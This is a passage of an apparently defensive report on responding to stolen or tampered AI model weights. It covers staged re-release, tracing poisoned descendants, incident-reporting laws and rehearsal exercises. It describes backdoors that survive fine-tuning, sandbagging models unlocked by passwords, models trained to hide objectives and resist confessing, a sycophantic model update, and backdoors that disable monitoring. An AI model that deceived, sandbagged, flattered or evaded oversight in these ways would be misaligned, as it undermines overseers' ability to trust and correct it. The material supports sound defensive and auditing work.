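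OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, even with an intact older version and no intruder to remove, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The earlier estimate of under an hour for the example model is realistic only if the older version is already running on reserved servers.

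Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its early assessment, the company said several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The user trial may have had the same bias, since it also relied partly on these ratings. A restored model that returns with new filters and newly patched software can have a similar problem, so the team should test the model, filters and software together.

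Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The promise to block releases over behavioural problems is probably the most useful for a recovery, because an experienced tester may notice a fault that nobody has written a test for.

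### Releasing to a small share of traffic

A staged release limits how many people a remaining fault can affect. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases with closer monitoring, but leaves the size and length of each phase to each organisation.

The first stage has to last long enough for the team to notice a fault. Suppose the example service sends a thousand answers a second, and the restored model handles 1% of them, or 864,000 a day. Suppose also that a fault spoils one answer in 100,000, and that monitoring or complaints alert the team to a tenth of those. The team can expect 0.86 reports on the first day, so there is a 42% chance that it gets none. After five days, that chance falls to 1.3%.

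Each customer should stay on one version during each stage of the rollout, and those still using the fallback model provide a comparison. The first group shouldn't include anyone for whom a wrong answer could be dangerous. Software can reduce the new model's share of traffic when a measure fails, but a person should approve every increase. A first week without problems is no evidence against a hidden backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the model serves everyone.

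An organisation can also restore functions one at a time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company saying it would use smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards before its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August 2026 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The operator of a customer-facing service could likewise restore plain chat first and connected tools later.

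The team also needs a safe version to return to if the new one fails. Rollback software often selects the previous version automatically, and after tampering that may be the altered model. The team should block the altered model and make the safe version the default for rollbacks. It should then practise switching back with only 1% of traffic, because the safe version may be unable to read memories or settings that the new one has saved.

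### The risks of an emergency release

Rushing a model into service can cause a second incident. Restoring an older version can bring back weaknesses in both its weights and its software. For example, restoring a complete serving stack from June 2025 could bring back the flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server that let outsiders steal models. The team should run the old weights on patched software and test the two together. It should also review every fix made since the old version and either reapply it or block the weakness another way.

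An organisation that releases a new version in a hurry may skip the test that would have caught its fault. It can often gain time with a narrower measure, such as switching off a tool or changing the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night. If it can't wait, it should still check the signature, repeat the original attack and run a short set of safety tests. It can keep connected tools switched off and set the emergency approval to expire after, say, 72 hours, so that the temporary release doesn't become permanent by default.

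### A sample release checklist

The last column shows which conditions come from a source and which are only illustrations. An organisation should choose its own figures based on the harm its model could do.

| Gate | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The team has rebuilt every machine whose state is in doubt | Hugging Face's practice, according to Red Sky Alliance |
| Credentials | The team has replaced every credential the intruder could have read | Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others. The exact condition is an illustration. |
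| Signing key | Servers load the newly signed model and refuse one signed with the old key | Illustration |
| Capability | No main benchmark score is more than two points below the last good version's | CoSAI for the test, illustration for the figure |
| Safety | The refusal rate on 10,000 harmful requests is no more than half a point lower | CoSAI for the test, illustration for the figures |
| Original attack | It works on the isolated old system and fails 300 times out of 300 on the new one | CoSAI for the test, illustration for the figures |
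| Hands-on testing | No expert tester has an unresolved concern | Adapted from OpenAI's promise to block releases over concerns it can't measure precisely |
| Approval | A named person outside the repair team approves in writing | O'Brien and colleagues for a formal process, illustration for the choice of person |
| First stage | For five days at 1% of traffic, the team finds no repeat of the fault, and complaints stay within 10% of the fallback's rate | CoSAI for phases, illustration for the figures |
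| Later stages | The same measures hold for two days each at 10% and 50% | CoSAI for phases, illustration for the figures |
| Way back | In a trial, the team returns all traffic to the fallback within 15 minutes | Illustration |
| Derived models and data | Each item has an owner and a decision to keep, rebuild or withdraw it | Illustration |

### Tracing what came from the affected model

Investigators may find an altered model only after other models have been built from it. Matsuoka warns that adapters, offline copies and quantised versions (copies with rounded weights) can stay in service after a developer withdraws the original. Investigators may also not know whether a backdoor survives quantisation.

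To trace these descendants, the developer needs a record for each model and dataset that lists the hashes of everything used to make it. The developer first finds every item whose record lists the affected checkpoint's hash, then searches for the hashes of those items, and continues until nothing new appears. Suppose the first search finds 40 customer fine-tunes and a set of five million synthetic training examples. The next finds a small model distilled from those examples, and the one after that finds six fine-tunes of the small model. A search for direct copies alone would have missed the last seven models. If the hashes are missing, the developer has to treat as affected everything made since the model was last known to be clean.

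The developer should repeat customer fine-tunes on the clean model. It can't assume that the customers' training removed a backdoor. In Kim and colleagues' tests, triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. If the developer has deleted the customers' data, as some contracts require, the customers will have to supply it again.

Synthetic data is usually cheaper to replace than to inspect. At RAND's price, generating five million new examples of 1,000 tokens costs about $25,000. Inspection may also miss the problem. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other had generated, provided both had started from the same base model. A developer should therefore retrain a distilled model on new examples even if the old ones look harmless.

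Some customers pin a version, meaning their software always requests the same one to keep its behaviour from changing. If an intruder altered that version after release, the developer can restore the original file under the same name. If the version was already poisoned at release, customers have to move to another, and their own tests may fail. The developer can find the accounts still using it in request logs, but should search several months of them because some programs run only monthly or quarterly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow developers to restrict or withdraw a model.

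Cloud partners may hold copies in several regions. The developer should ask each partner for the hash of every copy, including those in memory, and send test prompts through the partner's service to check the answers. A hash can't prove that a partner has deleted the old files, but the partner can confirm this in writing. If the partner holds only encrypted files and the developer controls the key, disabling the key stops the partner from loading them again.

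The measures above don't work for weights that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on such models largely unenforceable. The developer can remove the altered files from its own page, release a corrected version under a new number, and publish the altered files' hashes so that users can check their copies. Other people's quantised copies will have different hashes, so the developer should also list the known ones by name. If 100,000 people downloaded the model and 95% of them replace it, 5,000 will still have the old version. Publishing a backdoor's trigger would help those users filter it out, but would also let anyone use it against the copies still in service.

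## Who must be told, and when

A developer that discovers a theft may have to notify several authorities, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. Neither of the two US state laws written specifically for advanced AI clearly requires a developer to report a theft that hasn't hurt anybody. The rules below are in force or pending as of December 2026.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

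Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the Act reaches providers who place models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Under Article 55, these providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

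- death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted for the Commission by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The Code lists the copying of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 55 of the Act gives no number of days, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the deadlines to the Act.

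The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a disruption is enough to start it. While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks. It must keep the reports for at least five years, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

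The Code is voluntary. A developer that has signed it should report stolen weights within five days, but one that hasn't could argue that a theft with no known harm isn't a serious incident under the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay doesn't affect Article 55.

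### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example model would probably fall short. If each of its 10,000 processors performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total over 100 days is about 3.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's.

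A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
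4. a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen or altered weights therefore count under the first heading only if someone dies or is hurt. The second heading can cover later harm from a stolen copy, but only if the model contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

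SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this doesn't close the gap, because a theft that is about to cause its first death isn't yet a critical safety incident. A developer in that position should call the authorities anyway.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. As amended, it has the same computing threshold, four kinds of incident and 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report to a new office in the Department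 of Financial Services.

The original New York law was broader. Its definition covered "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including evidence from the compromise or release of weights, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The theft of a dangerous model could have qualified before anyone was hurt. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, who introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

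JD Supra expects companies to design their response procedures around New York's shorter deadline. Adopting that deadline is sensible, but a company that also adopted New York's definition would leave most thefts out of its procedures.

Both laws may still apply indirectly to a theft. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that promises in its framework to tell the government about any stolen weights violates the law if it doesn't. Frontier developers also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knows a thief has its model should therefore be careful about claiming that its filters keep dangerous people from using the model.

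### Listed companies and critical infrastructure

General cybersecurity rules are more likely to cover a theft with no injuries. US-listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the deadline as four days after the company decides that the incident is material, and the SEC's form specifies business days. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

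Because the filing is public, it is the most awkward of these notices for a company that has not yet fixed the flaw. The company can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder its response, and the US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require many more companies to report cyber incidents. They will have 72 hours to notify CISA once they reasonably believe that a substantial incident has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties are not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect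 in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Small businesses are generally exempt unless they meet separate criteria for their sector. The proposal would probably cover a large AI developer, although the final rule could narrow the scope. A substantial loss of confidentiality would make an incident reportable even if no one was injured.

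Other duties depend on the developer's business and what else the thief reached. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. If the thief took personal data, perhaps in a model fine-tuned on customers' records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend to 96 hours. A developer that counts as a cloud provider under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

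### A silent theft and an unreleased backdoor

A developer above both computing thresholds might face either of two incidents. In the first, an intruder copies the weights and nobody finds any sign that the copy has caused harm. In the second, the developer finds a backdoor in a model it hasn't released.

| Rule | Weights copied, no known harm | Backdoor found before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Report within five days | Report if an intruder planted it in a serious breach. Unclear if the poison came from a public website. |
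| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report under the weights provision | Usually no report, unless the model has already deceived its developer in ordinary use |
| SEC rule | Disclose if the theft is material to investors | Disclose if the breach or the resulting delay is material |
| CIRCIA, if the final rule resembles the proposal | Probably report, as a substantial loss of confidentiality | Possibly report, as a substantial loss of integrity |

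Under the exception in the second row, whether a developer must report a backdoor that switches off monitoring could depend on how the developer found it. If the backdoor switched off monitoring while employees were using the model for ordinary work, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it even though nobody was hurt. The exception wouldn't apply if the developer found the backdoor in a test designed to provoke such deception.

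Whether a theft is material depends on the company. The theft of a small listed developer's only advanced model could be material, while a conglomerate might reasonably conclude that the theft of one older checkpoint wasn't. In the backdoor case, repeating 40 days of training would cost $19.2 million. That is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it might make the incident material for one with $100 million.

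### A calendar for a stolen model

Suppose a developer confirms at noon on Monday 11 January 2027 that somebody has copied its weights, and that it did not have enough evidence for a reasonable belief before then.

| Latest time | Recipient | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, Tuesday 12 January | Police or another suitable authority | The theft has already caused death or injury and poses an imminent risk of more |
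| Noon, Thursday 14 January | Department of War | The developer is a cleared defence contractor and the incident falls under its reporting duty |
| Noon, Thursday 14 January | CISA | The CIRCIA rule has taken effect and covers the developer |
| Noon, Thursday 14 January | New York's Department of Financial Services | The theft has caused death or injury |
| Friday 15 January | SEC, in a public filing | The developer is listed in the US and decided on Monday that the theft was material |
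| Saturday 16 January | EU AI Office | The developer has signed the Code |
| Tuesday 26 January | California's Office of Emergency Services | The theft has caused death or injury |

If nobody has been hurt and the developer is privately owned, has no defence contracts and has lost no personal data, Saturday's report to the AI Office may be the only one due that month. The team should send it on Friday, because the usual EU extension for weekend deadlines may not apply to a voluntary code. If the developer hasn't signed the Code and CIRCIA isn't yet in force, it may have no fixed deadline.

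The 72-hour deadlines that run from a reasonable belief start when the evidence first supports that belief, even if formal confirmation comes later. If the logs already supported it at 6 p.m. on Sunday, those deadlines expire at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. The incident log should therefore record both when the evidence reached that point and when somebody formally confirmed the theft.

The SEC deadline can move later if the company needs more time to decide whether the theft is material. If it decides on Thursday 14 January that the theft is material, its four business days end on Thursday 21 January, because Monday the 18th is a public holiday. It shouldn't put off the decision to gain time, since the rule forbids unreasonable delay.

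One person should keep the list of deadlines and a shared sheet of facts. Otherwise, the team may tell New York that the thief took one checkpoint and later tell the EU that it was three, without explaining the change. California and New York both allow amended reports, and their forms require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, so the team can file a first report before the investigation is finished.

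### Notices that no law requires

Some of the most useful notices should go out long before these deadlines. The developer should tell its cloud partners within hours, because they may have the only surviving records of the intruder's traffic and may delete them automatically. It should ask them to preserve those records and check their own copies of the model. It should telephone them, since the intruder may be reading the developer's email.

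Customers need to hear quickly if they should stop using a version. Telling them that the company has "identified an issue" is useless to an engineer deciding whether to shut something down. A good notice includes:

- the exact version name and the file's hash, if customers hold a copy;
- the times between which the model may have given affected answers;
- what the alteration could have made it do, such as insert insecure code;
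- which version to use instead, and which past answers to check.

The last item is easy to forget once a customer has switched versions. Contracts may also set notification deadlines, so the plan should list those deadlines next to the legal ones.

After a theft, most customers don't need to stop using the live model. The developer should warn customers who let the model send payments or run commands that a thief may be able to test attacks on a copy. These customers may want to require human approval for these actions for a while. The developer should individually notify any customer whose data was used to fine-tune a stolen version.

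If the intruder used a flaw in shared software, other developers may be exposed too. The victim should tell the software's maintainer first, because only the maintainer can fix the flaw for everyone. If attacks continue, the victim can also privately warn other likely targets and describe a temporary defence, such as blocking outside access to one port. Carlini and colleagues gave this kind of private warning before publishing their extraction attack.

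Government agencies can sometimes do what a company can't, such as compare the intrusion with secret intelligence or seize a server. CISA accepts voluntary reports and introduced a more detailed form in November 2026. MeriTalk reports that victims use the form to describe the attacker's techniques in a standard vocabulary, so that the agency can connect incidents that look unrelated. The victim should also contact the police or the FBI early if it wants a criminal investigation, and mention any evidence that points to a foreign state.

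### How soon to disclose

In MeriTalk's article, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gives the main argument for early disclosure: "one organization's detection is another's protection". Suppose an attacker uses the same route to break into a new developer every five days. If the first victim waited the full 15 days that California allows, the attacker could reach three more. A warning within a day might prevent all three break-ins if the other developers can act on it. Early contact can also combine evidence held by different companies, as it did for OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026.

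There are good reasons to delay some disclosures. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps other attackers find it, so Wiz waited 81 days for NVIDIA's fix. An early alert may also be wrong. In the earlier example, two alarms together raised the probability of theft to only 18%. A developer that alerted every customer at that point would be wrong more than four times in five, and its customers might ignore the next alert.

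But these arguments apply mainly to telling the public, or to giving technical details to many people. They are much weaker against a private call to the software's maintainer or a government agency. The developer can tell them that it suspects a theft through a particular server, explain how sure it is, and correct the message later. It can publish the technical details once a fix is available. If a tampered model could endanger people, the developer should tell customers to stop using the affected version even before it knows the cause.

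Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The proposal covers publicly deployed frontier systems. Before releasing a system, its provider would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody.

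A theft could easily qualify. If a provider had argued that its model's trained refusals stop novices from getting help with cyberattacks, that argument would no longer hold for a stolen copy, because the thief can remove the refusals. A backdoor found before release would fall outside the proposal, although Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle also cover internal use.

Ortega bases the 24-hour limit on rules in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents immediately. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. The laboratory rule is the closest parallel to stolen weights, because an escaped organism, like a stolen copy, is beyond its owner's control. California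 and New York, by contrast, don't require a report until the theft has caused harm.

The comparison is less convincing about what the agency would do next. Ortega points out that the US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. No agency can halt the use of a stolen model with an order like that. The agency could warn other developers, look for signs that somebody is using the copy, and help likely targets prepare, but nobody has tested how much harm this would prevent.

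Ortega acknowledges that a provider may struggle to understand an incident within a day, so the first notice would be short, covering the events so far, their effects and the provider's response. Under the definition, providers could avoid reports by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The paper also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, which could matter a great deal when a provider has only one ambiguous alarm.

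Such a duty would need legislation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), includes incident reporting in all three of the compliance schemes it sketches for AI developers. It also considers voluntary intelligence sharing between companies and government. This would burden companies least, but the study rates it low for the security it achieves.

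A developer can adopt the 24-hour limit before a law requires it. It can choose the agency in advance, agree on a contact who answers at night, and authorise the duty officer to call when a theft of a dangerous model is likely but unconfirmed. The threshold for calling can be fairly low, because a false alarm made in a private call does very little harm.

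## Rehearsing the response and checking that it works

A response plan is useful only if somebody has tested each part of it, including calling the agency contact who is supposed to answer at night. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025, although this seems to leave out NovelAI's breach in 2022. Most response teams have therefore probably never dealt with a theft and have to practise through exercises.

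### What each kind of test can show

Tabletop exercises involve only discussion, while technical drills have staff carry out a recovery task on real machines. A simulated theft uses a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. In a planted backdoor test, someone hides a backdoor in a copy of a model, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it does.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
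|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The participants know who decides, and they decide in time | Whether the alarms, backups and access controls work |
| Technical drill | Staff can restore a checkpoint and serve it | Whether anyone would notice an attack, and whether the checkpoint is clean |
| Simulated theft | Staff notice and stop copying by this route | Other routes, more skilled thieves, and what to do about a copy that is already gone |
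| Planted backdoor | Investigators can find this type of hidden behaviour | Other types, and whether anyone would have suspected the model in the first place |

CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises and "red/blue prompt exercises", in which one group attacks a model with hostile prompts while another defends it. Neither would reveal that a backup won't load or that an alarm doesn't go off when someone copies the weights.

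Tabletop exercises also let people assume that their tools will work. A participant can say "we'll have an AI model analyse the logs" without having to try it. Commercial models refused to do this when Hugging Face needed it, and a drill with real attack samples would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

A basic technical drill is to pick a checkpoint at random, fetch its offline copy, check the signature, load it on a clean server and compare its outputs with recorded ones. For the example model, copying takes 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and hashing takes another eight. Finding the two people who hold the key will probably cause most of the delay.

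### Tabletop exercises since 2024

CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, ran its first AI exercise in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the four-hour exercise took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA also lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Palantir and several companies that specialise in securing AI as participants. They worked through a multistage incident involving an AI-enabled system and learned, among other things, whom to contact at other organisations.

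The participants disagreed about how much such incidents differ from ordinary ones. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system requires a different playbook from a typical hack. In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, a participant who works in AI security, suspected that AI is just another technique and that existing procedures can adapt to it. Each view fits part of the response to a stolen or altered model. Revoking an intruder's accounts is ordinary security work, but ordinary procedures offer little help in choosing which checkpoint to trust after data poisoning.

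josephtlucas also thought that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. A group like this one can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and companies may stay quiet because sharing looks riskier than it is worth, even when a channel exists. A better exercise would therefore ask a specific question, such as whether a developer would give a competitor the network addresses a thief had used, and what it would want in return.

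Scale AI hosted the second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA released the finished playbook in January 2025, said that about 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises, and promised regular updates. The playbook is about collaboration between organisations, so the exercises provide little evidence of whether any of them could restore a model. CISA's summary of the series gives the objectives and the first scenario but no measurements, such as how long participants took to decide.

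*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a one-hour In-Q-Tel role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes. Officials are relying on the tool to judge whether a video is genuine, and the answer could have grave geopolitical consequences. As with a theft, the participants have to act before they know what went wrong. Brennen argues that finding the cause can take weeks and that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan to cover that time.

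Brennen also wants organisations to decide in advance when to watch an intruder and when to stop one. This would be a good question for a theft exercise. Watching can reveal what the intruder is after, but an intruder copying data at 1 Gbit/s would take 45% of the example model in an hour.

Governments have also held exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members after criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. RAND runs a similar series in the United States that simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members. These exercises can prepare ministers for the similar crisis they might face if a thief used a stolen model,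 but they don't test whether a developer would have noticed the theft.

### Simulated thefts

A red team can rehearse a theft with fake weights. The developer can fill a terabyte of files with random numbers, name them like a checkpoint and let the team try to copy them to an outside machine that the developer controls. Nothing valuable is lost if the exercise goes wrong. The outside machine shouldn't be on any list of approved destinations, or the copying may not trigger the alarm.

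The defenders shouldn't know the date of the exercise, but a referee must be able to tell them at any hour whether an alarm is part of it. Otherwise they may dismiss a real attack as a drill. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with a hacking test in June 2026.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government organise red-team exercises at AI companies. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems. Separately, specialist firms would receive various levels of access and try to poison or sabotage a model. The two jobs are split because few teams are good at both. The exercises would begin with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year they could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

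One precedent for using independent attackers is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks and critical infrastructure with publicly available tools. It exposed weaknesses across the government and led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. The exercise is good evidence for using independent attackers, although it tested ordinary networks rather than AI models.

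The attacks on models would take place on separate computers with copies of the training software, because a mistake in a real training run could ruin the model. Banerjee and Aarne accept that this makes the exercise less realistic. They are also unsure how to test poisoning early in training, since later training may remove the poison. Splitting the exercise also means that nobody tests the handover. Defenders might catch the break-in but never check whether the intruder had changed the weights. One exercise in each series should therefore combine the two attacks.

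### Blind searches for hidden behaviour

In the best-known blind test of investigators, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the automated scoring used to train it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that found it had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. An organisation that hires outside investigators after an incident should therefore be ready to give them the weights and training data.

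All four teams examined a model that did have a hidden problem, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also gave the models harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

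In 160 person-hours, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and accused all three innocent ones. In a second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Guessing would have been right about two or three on average. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee. The result is still a strong reason to include clean models in any test that uses planted backdoors.

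Human investigators can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using an AI investigator that starts afresh every time. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each behaviour went into four copies trained in different ways, making 56 models in all. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

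With ordinary chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another AI model to write the openings of many texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format.

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. A team that practises on models trained one way may therefore greatly overestimate its chances against models trained another way.

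Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator. In two-thirds of the attempts where a simpler version of the text-continuation tool was available, the investigator never used it. In other cases, the investigator followed false leads from a noisy tool. Human investigators may make different mistakes, but an organisation should still test them together with their tools, because a detector's published success rate doesn't measure how well the organisation's own staff will use it.

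### The call for tested playbooks

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts where work on AI security would do the most good. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, a score that combined an item's importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing about it. They weren't in the top ten for importance alone, but the cost-effectiveness ranking suggests that playbooks would improve a neglected area with fairly little effort.

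The paper's section on incident response says that existing frameworks largely don't cover model theft or attacks on a model's integrity. It recommends tabletop and operational exercises on stolen models and compromised training pipelines. It also recommends that playbooks be "operationally validated", meaning that organisations have tried them in exercises before others adopt them, and that there be separate playbooks for developers, companies that deploy models, and regulators.

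These are expert opinions, and only 14 people scored the items in the workshop. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that some recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of influence. The case for testing playbooks doesn't depend much on the ranking, however, because an untested playbook may contain a step that nobody can carry out.

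### Rehearsing a retraining

None of the exercises above included retraining a large model from scratch, and cost is an obvious obstacle. Rehearsing the example model's full training run would take 100 days and cost $48 million. Banerjee and Aarne describe having to restart a frontier model's training as "financially catastrophic".

A developer can rehearse parts of the job for much less. It can load an older checkpoint and the eight terabytes of running averages on the whole cluster and train for an hour, which costs $20,000 in computing time. If the model's error on the training text closely matches the record from the original run, the developer knows it can resume from that checkpoint.

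It can also retrain a small model from start to finish. Before the drill, a referee puts a harmless marked file into the training data. The staff then use the lineage records to find every copy, remove them all and retrain the model. Running a hundred processors for a day costs $4,800. The drill tests the records and the procedure, but doesn't show that the staff could recognise real poisoned data or keep a 40-day run going on recently rebuilt machines.

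### A worked exercise

This exercise combines a tabletop discussion with two short technical tasks. In the scenario, the developer plans to release the example model at 9 a.m. on Thursday. A facilitator has changed one file in a test copy and runs the events of Tuesday and Wednesday in a single day. The time limits are illustrative and apply to actual working time.

| Time | Development | Decision | Pass condition |
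|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | A test server rejects the release candidate because one of its 200 files doesn't match the signed record. | Is this a fault or an incident, and who freezes the release? | The duty officer freezes the release within 15 minutes, and the team saves the bad file before downloading it again. |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | A second download fails too, but the offline copy passes. The build service's account changed the file at 3:40 a.m. on Sunday, and no engineer can explain why. | Which accounts and machines should the team cut off? | Within 30 minutes, every test credential on the build machine stops working. Within two hours, the team lists everything the account read or changed. |
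| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | The account also read a whole older checkpoint, and 1.1 terabytes left the network on Saturday night. | Does the team now believe that somebody stole the weights, and whom must it tell? | Within an hour, the team records when the evidence first supported that belief and lists the recipients and deadlines. The list matches one the lawyers prepared. |
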